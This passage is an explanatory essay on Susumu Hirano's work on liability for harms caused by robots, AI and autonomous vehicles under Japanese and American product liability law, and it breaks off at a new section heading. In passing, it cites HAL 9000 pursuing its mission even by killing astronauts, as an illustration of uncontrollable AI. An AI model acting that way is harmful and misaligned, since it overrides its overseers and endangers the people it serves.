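# Susumu Hirano on liability for harms caused by robots, AI and autonomous vehicles

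## Who Hirano is and the law he works with

Susumu Hirano (平野晋) is a law professor at Chuo University in Tokyo and a New York attorney who studies who should pay when a machine injures someone. His main fields are product liability, meaning a maker's duty to pay for harm caused by a defect in its product, and American tort law, the civil law of wrongful injury. He began applying both to robots in 2006, and later to artificial intelligence (AI) and self-driving cars. Japan has no separate liability statute for robots, so most of his work is about how to apply existing Japanese and American rules that were written without such machines in mind.

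### Career and writings

Hirano learned product liability on the defendant's side. After a law degree at Chuo, he joined Fuji Heavy Industries, the carmaker now called Subaru, and worked there from 1984 to 1993, according to Chuo University's profile *平野 晋 Susumu Hirano*. Chuo University's *AI・ロボット情報法特論* (2025), the page for a course he teaches, describes that work as handling product liability suits in the United States. From 1989 to 1991, the company sent him to study in America, where he earned a master's degree at Cornell and qualified for the New York bar. He then spent nine years as a lawyer in the NTT telecommunications group, the last four as head of the legal department at the mobile operator NTT Docomo, and moved to Chuo in 2004. His years at Fuji probably influenced his writing, which shows as much concern for makers who pay for someone else's mistake as for victims who go uncompensated.

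He has also advised the Japanese government on robots and AI, beginning in 2005–06 with an economy ministry study group mentioned in the author note to his *ロボット法* ("Robot Law", 2019). In 2018–19 he was one of Japan's representatives in the AI expert group of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies.

His first article on robots and product liability appeared in March 2006, and his textbook on American tort law in October of that year. The main texts on liability since then are these:

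- **2014:** a short column and a longer journal article on robot cars (September and December), and between them a commentary on a Japanese court case about a military helicopter whose engine lost power.
- **2017:** a book chapter on product liability "in the age of AI networks", and in November the first edition of "Robot Law".
- **2018:** a lecture in February, Hirano's *ロボットの製造物責任* (2018) ("Product liability for robots"), and later in the year his fullest treatment, Hirano's article *AI ネットワークと製造物責任* ("AI networks and product liability").
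- **2019:** an enlarged edition of "Robot Law", in October.
- **2022:** a lecture on legal personality for AI, and an article on hypothetical cases in which a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and has to hit someone.
- **2024:** the second enlarged edition of "Robot Law", in May.

The reading list for Hirano's 2025 course includes no later work of his on liability. His attention has partly moved to other risks. In his March 2025 slides, *AI法案とAI制度研究会*, he says he is now concerned about automated decisions about people, for instance in hiring, and excessive reliance on AI.

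### Negligence and the Product Liability Act

The general rule in Japan, under Article 709 of the Civil Code, is that a person who negligently injures someone must pay for the harm. The victim has to prove the negligence and that it caused the injury. This is hard for someone hurt by a factory-made product, since most of the evidence about how the product was designed and tested is in the maker's files. Parliament passed the Product Liability Act in 1994 to ease such difficulties, as Hironaka, Kawabata and Takahata explain in *Japan*, a guide for foreign lawyers.

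The reform had taken more than twenty years. Madden (1996), in *An Explanation of Japan's Product Liability Law*, dates the first plans to 1972. A group of scholars around the civil lawyer Sakae Wagatsuma published a draft in 1975, but the Act did not come into force until 1 July 1995.

Under Article 3 of the Act, a manufacturer owes compensation if a defect in a product it has delivered injures a person or damages other property. The victim does not have to prove that the manufacturer was careless, but must prove that the product was defective when it left the manufacturer and that the defect caused the harm. "Product" covers only manufactured or processed movable things, so Hirano reads the Act as excluding software by itself.

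Liability therefore depends on whether the product had a "defect". The current government translation of the *Product Liability Act* (1994), published by Japanese Law Translation, defines this as a lack of the safety that a product "should normally have", given the product's characteristics, its foreseeable use and the time of delivery. The earlier version used "ordinarily should provide", which is Hirano's wording in English. During the debates of June 1994, a member of parliament asked whose point of view a judge should take when applying this standard. A government official answered that the judge should take the view of an ordinary person, a category that includes both makers and consumers, and not that of the particular maker or victim.

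In the 2018 lecture, Hirano asked whether this definition was not "vague, abstract, and primitive", and compared it with an American text of the 1960s and a European directive of 1985. He also thinks the drafters left it vague on purpose. He has a point, because "normal" safety tells an engineer little about whether a design will pass. Chambers' *Product Liability and Safety 2025* (2025) still gives the same definition, and adds that faults of quality with no bearing on safety fall outside the Act. The government has added guidance for AI. The economy ministry, METI (2026), lists AI guidelines for businesses that date from April 2024 and were last revised in March 2026, and its own document has a section on problems of proof.

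Courts and scholars in Japan fill in the statutory definition with three kinds of defect, which they share with American law.

An item has a *manufacturing defect* when it departs from its maker's own plan. In his lecture, Hirano cites the first published Japanese decision on product liability, a 1999 Nagoya case about foreign matter in a fast-food restaurant's orange juice. Even if the recipe for the juice is sound, a cup containing foreign matter departs from it.

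A *design defect* is a flaw in a product's plan, so every unit built to that plan has the same danger. Hirano's example is a car designed without an airbag. The factory builds each car as designed, and a collision paralyses an occupant in all four limbs when an airbag would have limited the harm to light injuries.

A *warning defect* exists when the maker cannot remove a danger and fails to tell users what they need to know about it. A lawyer who represents injured consumers gives an example in NIBEN Frontier (2025), a Tokyo bar journal. An infant died after becoming trapped in a bed guard, a rail meant to stop a child from falling out of bed, and the court found the product's instructions and warnings defective.

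For robot cars, Hirano notes in the lecture, commentators expect disputes to centre on design and warnings.

### Why Hirano prefers "defect liability"

Japanese writers often call product liability "no-fault liability" because the victim need not prove carelessness. Hirano considers this label misleading because it invites the argument that nothing resembling fault can ever matter in a product case, and he proposes "defect liability" instead. Under the Act, harm alone does not make the maker liable. The maker of a kitchen knife, for example, owes money for a cut finger only if the knife lacked the safety that a knife should normally have.

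In the notes to the 2018 article, Hirano traces the label to the origins of American product liability in manufacturing defects, the occasional bad items that mass production cannot avoid. One of the early cases he cites is *Escola v. Coca-Cola Bottling* (1944), in which a soft-drink bottle broke in a waitress's hand. Hirano says liability in such a case really is without fault, since a court can compare the broken bottle with the maker's own specification, and how careful the factory was makes no difference. He says Japanese lawyers imported American law at this stage and kept equating product liability with no-fault liability after American law had moved on.

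The law changed as design and warning cases arrived. A product with a design defect matches its specification exactly, so comparing the two reveals nothing wrong, and the court needs a standard from outside the product. American courts came to use reasonableness, asking whether a sensible maker, weighing costs against benefits, would have chosen a safer design or given a better warning. The Restatement (Third) of Torts (1998), an influential summary of American law by a private body of judges, professors and practitioners, treats these cases differently from manufacturing defects. A manufacturing defect makes the seller liable "even though all possible care was exercised", while the rules on design and warnings refer to a reasonable alternative design (a safer feasible design against which the court compares the actual one) and to reasonable instructions. As early as 1997, the subtitle of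 an article by Hirano on the Restatement referred to the "death of no-fault liability" and to negligence dressed up as defect liability.

This is convincing as an account of American law, but the evidence for Japan is more mixed. Hirano can point out that the government spoke of introducing "defect liability" when it presented the bill to parliament in June 1994, and that the trade ministry's commentary on the Act used the same term. He admits that the Economic Planning Agency's commentary was more guarded. The Act's definition does not mention reasonableness or distinguish between kinds of defect, and the American Restatement does not bind Japanese courts. Hirano maintains that Japanese courts already compare alternative designs, yet his university profile describes him as still working to have the American test widely adopted in Japan. His reading of the Act therefore partly describes the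 law and partly proposes what it should be.

### What AI changes

The first of two starting points in Hirano's analysis of AI is that it can cause physical harm once it is part of a car or a robot. A software error can then make the machine move and injure someone, including a passer-by who never bought or used it. Hirano takes this point from American scholars, among them Ryan Calo, who wrote in 2015 that robotics combines the free flow of information with the capacity for physical harm. Putting AI in a machine has two legal consequences. The machine is a movable thing, so the Product Liability Act applies to it, even though the Act does not cover the AI alone. Contract terms that limit liability also do not hold for injuries to people, a point Hirano's lecture takes from an American survey of the law on connected cars.

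He does not conclude that such machines are bad for safety, and in the same lecture he cites an American estimate that 94 percent of crashes can be tied to a human choice or error. That estimate is the main argument for robot cars. But as the human driver does less, the maker will be responsible for a larger share of the remaining accidents.

The second starting point is a pair of weaknesses in AI, uncontrollability and opacity. Uncontrollability means that an AI may act in ways its developer did not intend, and opacity means that it may be impossible to find out why. Hirano likes to illustrate the first with HAL 9000, the computer in the film *2001: A Space Odyssey*, which tries to complete its mission even if that means killing the astronauts. A more ordinary example, from his university profile, is a conversational AI whose operator had to suspend the service after it produced discriminatory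 language.

Each weakness causes trouble at a different point in a lawsuit. If a robot makes an unintended movement, the court has to decide whether its maker should have designed it with better safeguards. If nobody can trace the cause of the movement, the victim may be unable to prove a defect, and a maker that has paid the victim may be unable to show that the AI supplier was at fault. Hirano's 2018 article ends by advising manufacturers to understand both weaknesses before putting AI into a product, look for design measures that reduce them, and perhaps demand improvements from the AI supplier.

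The publisher's flyer for Hirano's *ロボット法* presents the two weaknesses as the book's central theme. In a review of the book, Ikeda (2021) also considered the chapter on them the most important, but was critical of the book overall. Ikeda thought it covered a great deal without going deep enough for specialists or explaining enough for beginners, and that it reported cases and official principles more than it answered how the law should change. Ikeda still recommended it to newcomers for its breadth. The criticism also fits parts of the 2018 article, which goes through a set of government AI principles one by one and often stops once it has identified the legal issue. However, Hirano does take a position on the purpose of liability and argue for it.

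### Compensation and deterrence

Liability law can compensate people who have been hurt, and it can deter accidents. Hirano puts deterrence first, based on an argument from the economic analysis of law. Damages awarded after an accident only move the loss from the victim to the defendant, leaving society as a whole no richer, whereas a rule that prevents the accident avoids the loss.

Suppose a company sells 10,000 robots without an emergency stop, and one of them causes an injury that costs 50 million yen. If a court orders the company to pay, the victim recovers 50 million yen and the company loses the same amount. Now suppose an emergency stop would have cost 1,000 yen per robot, or 10 million yen in total, and would have prevented the injury. A company that expects to pay for injuries will install it, and society is better off by 40 million yen. American lawyers express this comparison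 in the Hand formula, which Hirano cites in his lecture. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L,

where B is the burden of the precaution, P the probability of the accident and L the size of the loss. In the example B is 1,000 yen per robot, while P × L is 50 million yen divided by 10,000, or 5,000 yen.

Liability also works through prices. A maker that has to pay for the injuries its product causes must charge more for it, so fewer people buy the dangerous version. Economists call this internalising a cost, and Hirano regards it as central to the purpose of tort law. If the only aim were to compensate injured people, he argues, social security could do it, and there would be little reason for a separate law of liability.

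This ordering fits poorly with Article 1 of the Act, which gives the Act's purpose as the protection of victims. Hirano himself cites comparative work finding that Japan and continental Europe, unlike the United States, tend to treat compensation for road accidents as a way of sharing losses fairly. Moving a loss can also do good even when the total in yen stays the same, because a loss that would ruin one injured person is bearable when thousands of buyers each pay a small part of it through the price. Hirano accepts that concern for victims may justify making a manufacturer pay for a failure that really came from someone else's AI. But he objects that this fails to deter the AI supplier, which bears none of the cost and so has no financial reason to make its system safer.

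## When the design of a robot counts as defective

The Product Liability Act requires the safety a product "should normally have", but gives courts no method for deciding whether a design meets that standard. Hirano takes his method from the American Restatement. A court finds a design defective if the victim proposes a reasonable alternative design (RAD) and shows that the maker acted unreasonably in leaving it out.

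### Why a safer alternative is not enough

For the car without an airbag, the alternative design is the same car with one. Proposing an alternative is usually the easy part because, as Hirano's 2018 article points out, the victim can do it with hindsight. After an accident, everyone knows which part hurt the victim, and an engineer can nearly always think of a guard, a sensor or a slower motor that would have helped. Makers would lose almost every case if proposing an alternative were enough to prove a defect.

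James Henderson and Aaron Twerski, the American law professors who drafted the Restatement, therefore call the rule a "dual requirement". In a passage Hirano quotes in his 2018 lecture, they write that the "mere availability of a safer design" does not make the actual design defective.

A maker can have good reasons to reject a safer-looking design, including that the change may create new dangers. In *Dawson v. Chrysler*, which an American federal appeals court decided in 1980, a police officer was paralysed when his car slid off a wet road and hit a steel pole sideways. His lawyers argued that Chrysler should have built a stiffer body. Chrysler replied that a stiffer body would make many other collisions worse, because a body that crumples absorbs the force of a crash. The officer won, but the judges worried that another jury might one day find the stiffer car defective. Under the Restatement,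 courts must consider the overall safety of the product. An alternative design that would have protected the victim is not enough to prove a defect if it adds equal or greater dangers.

The design change may also remove something users value. Hirano's example is takeaway coffee, which would be safer but less enjoyable if it were served cooler. Similarly, a household robot too weak to lift a kettle cannot spill boiling water on anyone, but it would also be less useful in a kitchen.

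Courts can also consider how a proposed design change would affect price, durability, repair, appearance and the range of products on sale. They weigh only that change, not the merits of the whole product, so a very useful robot can still be defective because it lacks a cheap part.

Hirano cites his own 2013 article on Japanese cases to support his claim that Japanese courts already compare alternative designs. He sounds less sure in the lecture, where he puts "?!" after the same claim. Kabe, Hirano and colleagues (2009) were more cautious. They wrote in *サービスロボットにおける安全設計の妥当性判断基準* ("Criterion for the validity of safety design of service robots") that fewer than 100 Japanese product liability suits had reached judgment, and that nobody could yet verify how the courts would treat the RAD test. It is plausible that Japanese courts compare designs, because any judge asking what safety is "normal"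 is likely to look at safer ones. It is harder to show that they also require proof that leaving out the safer design was unreasonable. South Korean law is clearer because the legislature wrote the RAD test into the product liability statute in 2000.

### A robot without a kill switch

Hirano applies the test to a robot that injures someone nearby when its AI suddenly malfunctions. The maker had not fitted a kill switch, a safety device that shuts down a machine when it goes out of control. The victim proposes the same robot with a kill switch, and the court may find that leaving out the switch was a design defect.

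This example suits the test well because the switch is separate from the AI. To propose a switch, the victim only has to show that cutting the power would have stopped the robot in time, whereas proposing a better AI would require understanding a system that its own developer may be unable to explain.

Whether the omission was unreasonable depends on costs and benefits. Hirano gives no figures, so the ones here are illustrative. Suppose the switch costs 20,000 yen per robot and prevents an expected loss (P × L in the Hand formula) of 100,000 yen. The maker has saved 20,000 yen by exposing people to an expected loss five times as large, so the design looks defective.

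Now suppose the switch sometimes stops the robot when nothing is wrong. A robot that lifts hospital patients might freeze halfway and drop one. If such stops add 90,000 yen of expected loss, the switch reduces the total expected loss by only 10,000 yen, which is less than it costs. Leaving it out now looks reasonable, even though the switch would have saved this victim. In court, the parties would probably dispute the 90,000 yen figure, and the maker's test records would be the best evidence.

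Hirano predicts that courts will come to treat a product as lacking normal safety if its maker left out a feasible way of preventing accidents, such as a kill switch or a second AI that monitors the first. He also values kill switches because they give society time to work out how to deal with a technology that is developing faster than the rules for it.

The test can also guide engineers before a product goes on sale. Kabe, Hirano and colleagues proposed using it to certify service robots, which work close to people. The maker first reduces risks under the international safety standards. If a hazard that could kill or seriously injure someone remains, the certifier checks whether a reasonable alternative design would reduce it. If so, the certifier tells the maker to redesign the robot; otherwise the robot can pass, provided the manual names the hazard. This fits Hirano's emphasis on deterrence,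 since the maker considers the alternative design while there is still time to prevent an accident.

### What ordinary people expect

American courts used to rely mainly on the consumer expectations test, under which a product is defective if it is more dangerous than an ordinary consumer would expect. Hirano thinks the test failed once courts had to judge the design of complicated machines. Few people have a definite idea of how a car's software should respond to a skid, so a jury has little basis for deciding whether the design is defective, and the maker cannot tell in advance what the law requires.

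Hirano thinks the consumer expectations test still works where expectations are clear. Nobody expects foreign matter in orange juice, or a bottle that breaks in the hand. The test can also settle simple design cases. In *Campbell v. General Motors* (1982), a passenger who fell on a bus blamed the lack of a handrail, and the California Supreme Court held that a jury could decide this without expert witnesses. In complicated cases, Hirano treats expectations as one factor in the comparison with the alternative design. A company that advertises that its car can drive itself will therefore find it harder to defend leaving out a safeguard.

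Japan's version of the test refers to an "ordinary person", but Hirano thinks consumer attitudes still influence judges. He cites a 2012 Osaka High Court ruling on konjac jelly, a firm, chewy sweet on which a small child had choked. The court considered public awareness of the danger when it found no defect. Hirano infers that judges may also consider public attitudes to AI when they assess a product that contains it.

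That could help either side. People who think robots are dangerous expect less safety from them, which favours the maker. But the konjac ruling is a weak guide to injuries outside the home, where people may be unable to avoid a danger they know about. A parent who knows that a jelly is a choking hazard can keep it away from a child, but a pedestrian who distrusts robot cars still has to cross the road.

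In the lecture, Hirano applies each rule to a car that injures someone after a hacker takes control of it. Under the RAD test, the victim has to propose a design that would have resisted the attack. Under the consumer expectations test, the court has to decide whether people should expect a car to resist it, and the answer may change as technology and public awareness develop. According to Chambers, no Japanese court had directly ruled by 2025 on whether a security weakness is a "defect" under the Act. The closest case it gives is a 2014 contract ruling, in which a Tokyo court held a developer liable for leaving a website open to a well-known kind of attack. By analogy, a car might be defective if its security fell below the technical level at the time it was delivered.

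### Liability for a whole category

A few American courts have suggested that a product can be defective even when no safer version exists, if it is so dangerous and of so little use that no reasonable person would choose it. Lawyers call this category liability. The Restatement's example is a toy gun that fires hard pellets. If children want it because it is realistic, a gun that fires soft pellets is no substitute, and a court could find the toy defective only by condemning hard-pellet toy guns as a category.

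Hirano doubts that this would apply to robot cars. In the lecture he asks whether a connected car so dangerous and of so little use would ever reach the market. He had been more worried about service robots. In his 2006 textbook, which Kabe, Hirano and colleagues cite, he warned that one bad accident might lead people to see them all as inherently dangerous and end the industry before it had properly begun. The 2009 paper also raises an objection of principle, using tobacco as the example: it is doubtful whether courts in a democracy should use damages to remove a product that the legislature has left on sale. Hirano's later view is probably right for cars, given how many crashes involve human error, but a robot that is little more than a novelty would be easier to condemn as defective.

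### Warnings and unknown dangers

Hirano says both Japanese and American law require makers to remove a danger through the design where they can, and to rely on warnings only for what remains. If the kill switch is worth its cost, a robot without one is defective even if it carries a sticker reading "this robot may move unexpectedly". The sticker would also do little for a passer-by, who may not see it until the robot is moving.

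Warnings matter more in partly automated cars, where the driver has to take over when the system reaches its limits. Hirano mentions a May 2016 Tesla crash and asks how such a car should alert its driver, but does not answer the question.

A maker might instead raise the development risk defence in Article 4 of the Act. It escapes liability if it proves that scientific and technical knowledge at the time of delivery did not allow anyone to recognise the defect. Courts read this defence narrowly, judging it by the most advanced knowledge available anywhere in the world rather than what a typical company in the industry knew.

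Hirano relies on a 2005 Tokyo High Court ruling about food poisoning from a fish that contained ciguatera toxin. The defendant argued that even the world's best science offered no quick and simple way to detect the toxin before cooking. The court rejected this defence because the Act requires proof that nobody could have recognised the defect, and proof that nobody could have removed the danger does not meet that requirement.

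Hirano accepts that AI makers have a better chance of using the defence than makers of ordinary machines, because AI is at the frontier of technology. But he thinks the 2005 ruling will block the defence in practice, because a robot maker knows that AI can behave in unintended ways, even if it may be unable to prevent every unintended movement.

His conclusion depends on how specifically a court describes the defect. The maker may know that AI systems make mistakes in general but have no way to know that this one will misread a child's raised arm as a command. The defence fails if the defect is the general tendency, but the maker has an argument if it is the particular error. Hirano does not discuss this choice, although the fish case supports him to some extent, since the defendant lost even though it had no practical way to identify the poisonous fish. American law is in principle more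 generous to makers, because it limits liability for designs and warnings to foreseeable risks. The difference may be small for machines, since experts can usually foresee how a machine might injure someone, according to the Restatement's commentary.

### Software updates after sale

Under the Act, whether a product is defective depends on its condition when the maker delivered it, which makes the Act hard to apply to cars that receive new software later. Suppose a car leaves the factory with sound brakes, and two years later an update makes them respond too slowly. The car had no defect at delivery. According to Chambers, the Act may therefore not apply, and lawyers are considering negligence claims under Article 709 of the Civil Code against whoever carried out the update. The victim would then have to prove carelessness, which the Act does not require.

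The manufacturer may also be liable for negligence. In 2012, the Tokyo District Court held a manufacturer liable after a series of deaths and injuries because it had not warned owners or immediately inspected and recalled the product. Chambers thinks the same reasoning could apply to a carmaker that learns of a faulty update and does nothing.

Hirano said in his lecture that manufacturers' duties after sale were likely to grow. Manufacturers once had no easy way to reach the owners of their products, but a company that can send software to a car can also send a warning or a repair. He takes this argument from the American scholar Bryant Walker Smith. The argument gives courts a reason to expect more of manufacturers after sale, but it does not bring the updates themselves under the Act.

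### When every choice hurts someone

The RAD test is hardest to apply when a self-driving car cannot avoid a crash and its software determines who gets hurt. In the "bridge problem", which Hirano adapts from American writers, a car with one occupant meets a bus on a bridge. The car can go through the railing and sacrifice its occupant, or protect the occupant and endanger everyone on the bus.

Hirano reports an answer from Mark Geistfeld, an American tort law professor, who applies the Hand formula to lives instead of money. If going through the railing would kill one person and staying on the road would kill five, and each life counts equally, the burden of the precaution is one life and the expected loss without it is five. A carmaker whose design sacrifices many bystanders to save a few occupants would therefore be negligent.

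Hirano calls this utilitarian reasoning and attributes it to Geistfeld without adopting it. One objection comes from a 2016 study by Jean-François Bonnefon and colleagues, which is on the reading list for Hirano's 2025 course. They found that people approved of cars that sacrifice their occupants to save more lives, but preferred not to buy one. If such a design discourages people from buying cars that are safer overall, it may cause more deaths than it prevents.

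Hirano's own example is harder because the same number of people are at risk either way. Another vehicle hits a self-driving car from behind, and the self-driving car cannot avoid striking one of two cars ahead, one carrying a man and the other a woman. Hirano asks the reader to assume that women are statistically more likely to die in such collisions. The software minimises the expected harm by steering into the man's car, and he survives with serious injuries.

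Hirano asks whether this was unfair discrimination and whether the design was defective, but answers neither question. He says only that a court would normally compare the design with an alternative. But the obvious alternative would injure the woman instead, and probably more seriously. At a June 2022 symposium, *最新技術が直面する「命の選択」* ("Life-and-death choices facing new technology"), he called the problem unresolved, because whichever way the car turns, a bereaved family can say that the design was defective. He also relayed a student's question about whether a state rule favouring women would breach the constitutional guarantee of equality.

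He is more willing to take a position on Germany's approach. In 2017, a German government ethics commission prohibited choosing victims by personal features such as age or sex, and rejected sacrificing one person to save several. In a 2022 article on crash dilemmas, Hirano questions whether Japan would accept such a strict rule. He compares it with the German constitutional ruling against shooting down hijacked airliners, and asks what Japanese people would want if the aircraft were heading for a nuclear power station. In one of his classes, 36 students favoured shooting down the airliner and 8 opposed it. Hirano suggests that Japan might allow weighing lives in limited, exceptional cases, but he does not say which crashes would qualify.

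Masahiro Yoshida, an engineer at the 2022 symposium, doubted that cars could carry out such choices. He said a car braking at full force can hardly steer and is likely to spin or roll over if it turns. When he worked on self-driving cars at NTT, the safest and fairest design his team could build simply braked. If he is right, a victim who proposes a car that steers towards the lesser harm may fail at the first step, because the alternative would not work.

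## What happens when nobody can show why the machine failed

Opacity makes it hard for the victim to prove a defect. It also makes it hard for a manufacturer that has paid the victim to bring a recourse claim, which seeks to recover the money from whoever was at fault. If the manufacturer blames the AI supplier, it must prove that the AI failed and not some other part of the machine. Courts have an established way of helping the victim, but they offer the manufacturer much less help.

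### Inferring a defect from the circumstances

Under the malfunction doctrine, a court can infer a defect from circumstantial evidence when the victim cannot identify a specific one. The American Restatement, which Hirano quotes in his 2018 lecture, sets two conditions. The incident must be of a kind that ordinarily results from a product defect, and it must not have resulted solely from causes other than a defect that existed at the time of sale. The word "solely" helps victims because a court can still infer that a car was defective when the driver contributed to the crash, for example by reacting too slowly to a runaway car.

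The malfunction doctrine grew out of a rule in negligence law, *res ipsa loquitur*, Latin for "the thing speaks for itself". If a barrel falls from a warehouse window onto a passer-by who doesn't know what happened inside, a court can infer that someone was careless, because barrels rarely fall out of windows otherwise. The doctrine applies the same reasoning to defects, and some American lawyers call it "defect ipsa loquitur".

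An invented example shows how the two conditions work together. Suppose a type of robot arm has suddenly struck bystanders 100 times, and that 60 of these incidents came from a defect, 25 from poor maintenance and 15 from misuse. Without other evidence, the chance that a defect caused a particular incident is 60 percent. If the service records rule out poor maintenance, the chance rises to 60 in 75, or 80 percent. If a video also rules out misuse, a defect is the only cause left, and nobody has had to explain how the AI works. Evidence against other causes matters especially in Japan, where courts require a high degree of probability, while American civil courts normally require only that a fact be more likely than not.

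Hirano found a Japanese counterpart in a February 2013 Tokyo High Court ruling about a military helicopter that came down when its engine lost much of its power. The court held that the claimant did not have to identify and prove a specific defect. The title of Hirano's commentary, which appears in his 2018 article, mentions that the helicopter was properly maintained and in normal use. These facts make poor maintenance and misuse unlikely causes, as the service records and video do in the robot example.

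A military operator keeps detailed maintenance records, which ordinary consumers rarely do. In a judgment published by the Courts of Japan, a man claimed that his mobile phone had burned his left thigh in 2003. The first court dismissed his claim, but the appeal court awarded him about 2.2 million yen of the 5.5 million he sought. Hirano also cites a warning by Jun Masuda, a Japanese writer on product liability, that claims can fail when the circumstantial evidence is too weak. Under the doctrine, victims don't have to explain why the machine failed, but they still have to provide evidence about the circumstances of the failure.

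### The hacked car

Hirano also applies the doctrine to his example of the hacked car. Researchers showed in 2015 that they could hack a Jeep Cherokee remotely. Suppose a hacked car leaves a clear road and hits a pedestrian, and no expert can find the security weakness that let the hacker in.

The court would begin by asking whether crashes like this ordinarily result from some defect. It would then look for evidence against other causes, including a mistake by the people in the car. In the lecture, Hirano suggests three things to check:

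- **The car's age.** A fairly new car is less likely to have failed through wear, and its defect is more likely to date from the time of sale.
- **Similar accidents.** If other cars of the same model have crashed in ways that suggest a malfunction, they may share a flaw.
- **Updates and maintenance.** If the owner ignored a software update that would have stopped the hacker, the maker can blame the owner.

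If the evidence favours the pedestrian on these points, the court can infer that the car was defective and that the defect caused the injury.

The doctrine works better for a car that misbehaves for no known reason than for one known to have been hacked, because it applies only if the kind of accident in question ordinarily results from a defect. A sound helicopter engine does not normally lose power, but no computer can resist every attack, and a skilled hacker might break into a car with normal security. The hacker's involvement does not rule out a defect, because poor security may also have contributed to the crash. But the pedestrian still needs some evidence that the security was poor, such as a series of similar attacks on the same model.

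Car owners may also be unable to take the problem to court before anyone is hurt. Hirano cites *Cahen v. Toyota* (2015), in which a federal court in California held that the claimants could not sue over weak security without evidence that harm had occurred.

### The Camry outside the school

Hirano's main example of unexplained software behaviour is a 2013 ruling about a Toyota Camry by James Selna, a federal judge in California. The driver, Ida St. John, was 83, according to Claims Journal's *Toyota Loses Bid to Get Acceleration Suit Thrown Out* (2013). In April 2009 she stopped her 2005 Camry at a stop sign outside an elementary school in Columbus, Georgia.

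The driver testified that the car accelerated as soon as she took her foot off the brake, although she had not touched the accelerator, and that braking did not slow it (Selna, 2013, *In re Toyota Motor Corp. Unintended Acceleration Marketing, Sales Practices*). The car crossed the school yard, hitting several obstacles, including a brick column at the entrance to the gymnasium. She died in 2012, and her estate continued the case.

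Toyota argued that the driver had pressed the accelerator by mistake. The estate blamed the software controlling the throttle, which regulates the engine's power. Both sides relied on expert witnesses, and Selna had to rule on challenges to 16 of them. He acknowledged that no single expert for the estate could show that a particular defect had caused the crash. The estate also had no admissible evidence of a specific defect that could have opened the throttle while the engine was idling.

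Toyota asked Selna to decide the case in its favour without a trial. He ruled for Toyota on the claims of negligence and manufacturing defect, but allowed a jury to hear the claims of design defect and failure to warn. The case was in California because the federal courts had grouped many Toyota lawsuits there, but Selna applied Georgia law. He held that Georgia law does not require a victim to identify a specific defect, and that the estate did not have to disprove pedal error before the trial. If the jurors believed St. John's testimony that she had not pressed the accelerator, they would rule out the only competing explanation.

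Hirano is more interested in another reason Selna gave, which was that the Camry's software kept no record of its own failures. Selna reasoned that a record showing no faults would have supported Toyota, but without one, the lack of evidence of a software failure was "merely inconclusive".

For example, suppose that 200 crashes like this one occurred, half caused by software faults and half by pedal errors, and that a recording system would catch 90 percent of the software faults. The record would be clean in all 100 pedal-error crashes and in 10 of the software-fault crashes. The chance that a car with a clean record had a software fault would therefore be 10 in 110, or about 9 percent. If the cars kept no records, the chance would stay at 50 percent.

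Hirano reads the ruling as criticism of Toyota for choosing software that could not record malfunctions. He also cites the American law professor Henry Perritt, who thought the ruling might lower the standard of proof for victims when a company fails to record relevant data. The passages Hirano quotes support a narrower reading. Selna held that Toyota could not rely on a lack of evidence when its own software had no way of recording that evidence, but he did not make Toyota prove that the software had worked.

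Hirano infers from this case that the maker of a product with opaque AI may have to show that the AI did not cause an accident, and that the court may treat the maker unfavourably if it cannot. This is a reasonable prediction about how cases will go, because a maker with no records has little to answer with once a victim has enough evidence to reach a jury. But it goes further than the ruling if read as a statement of the law.

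Hirano says it is unclear how widely other American courts will follow the decision. Even courts applying Georgia law disagree. In *Meade v. Ford Motor Company*, another federal court required "direct, competent evidence" of a defect and held that only experts could provide it. Hirano still teaches the Toyota case in his 2025 course, which also assigns Bryan Casey's 2019 article "Robot Ipsa Loquitur".

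Juries may also judge such disputes poorly. A 2016 article in IEEE Technology and Society Magazine argued that, in another trial about Toyota's software, convincing but unsound technical evidence had led the jury to an apparently wrong conclusion. The writer disclosed that several carmakers had hired his company after he reviewed the trial. The concern still applies to the St. John case, where Selna left jurors to choose between two explanations when the experts had been unable to settle which was right.

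### From recording accidents to preventing them

One answer to the problem in the Camry case is to fit cars with event data recorders, which store technical information for a few seconds before, during and after a crash. A US federal rule sets standards for these recorders but lets carmakers choose whether to install them. Hirano says American law requires them, but the 2014 American article he cites bases this on that same rule. He also reports that California and Nevada require recorders in self-driving cars, and that a study group at Japan's transport ministry suggested encouraging their use.

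A recorder could have settled much of the dispute about the Camry by showing whether anyone had pressed the accelerator. But if everyone agreed that the AI had steered the car into a wall and the question was why, a few seconds of speed and pedal data would not answer it, and even a full record of what the AI received and did might not. The victim may not need that answer, however, because proof that the car steered itself off a clear road already strongly supports an inference of defect.

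Hirano wants to limit the duty to keep records to what is necessary, since recording everything would heavily burden companies. He cites a government's draft principles for using AI, which suggest keeping a record of an AI's inputs and outputs when the AI could endanger life, health or property. The records would cover what investigators need to find the cause of an accident and prevent another.

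This also leads him to predict that courts will require feasible safeguards. He reasons that if society expects makers to record accidents, the law will come to require them to prevent accidents too. A monitoring AI could do both, by stopping a dangerous movement and keeping a record if it fails. Hirano's real reason for this step is deterrence. The Toyota ruling provides little support for it because Selna was dealing only with evidence.

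### When the accident was hard to foresee

A victim who proves a defect may still lose if the harm was too remote from it. American lawyers call this limit proximate cause, and courts often apply it by asking whether the defendant could have foreseen the harm. The foreseeability test might help the makers of AI, since an AI can behave in ways that nobody intended. In his lecture, Hirano asks whether an accident caused by an uncontrollable and opaque AI is foreseeable, but leaves the question open.

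He also uses *Tieder v. Little*, a 1987 Florida case, to show that proximate cause can reach surprisingly far. A car pinned a student against a brick wall, which collapsed and killed her. The appeal court allowed a claim against those responsible for the wall, even though they could hardly have foreseen what would make it fall.

Similar reasoning would make it hard for a carmaker to defend itself by arguing that its AI is unpredictable. The maker can easily foresee that a self-driving car might hit someone, even if it may be unable to foresee why the car will mount the pavement. The defence would be stronger if the type of harm was unusual. Suppose a cleaning robot misunderstands an instruction and turns on a gas cooker, causing a fire. Its maker may have foreseen collisions and trapped fingers, but not a fire started in this way.

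Hirano notes that in Japan the debate about this limit has mostly concerned stolen cars. Stolen cars are a useful comparison for hacked cars, because a hacker also takes control without permission. The hacker's crime is a weak reason to excuse the carmaker, since poor security is dangerous because it lets hackers take over the car.

The philosopher H. L. A. Hart and the lawyer Tony Honoré argued that a free and deliberate human act can break the chain of causation. Nobuaki Yamamoto (2021) uses their theory to examine cases in which an AI's decision comes between human conduct and the harm. If such a decision counted as a free act, makers could escape liability whenever their AI did something unexpected. Hirano treats unintended behaviour as a weakness of the product, so on his view it should not break the chain.

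### When the manufacturer pays for someone else's AI

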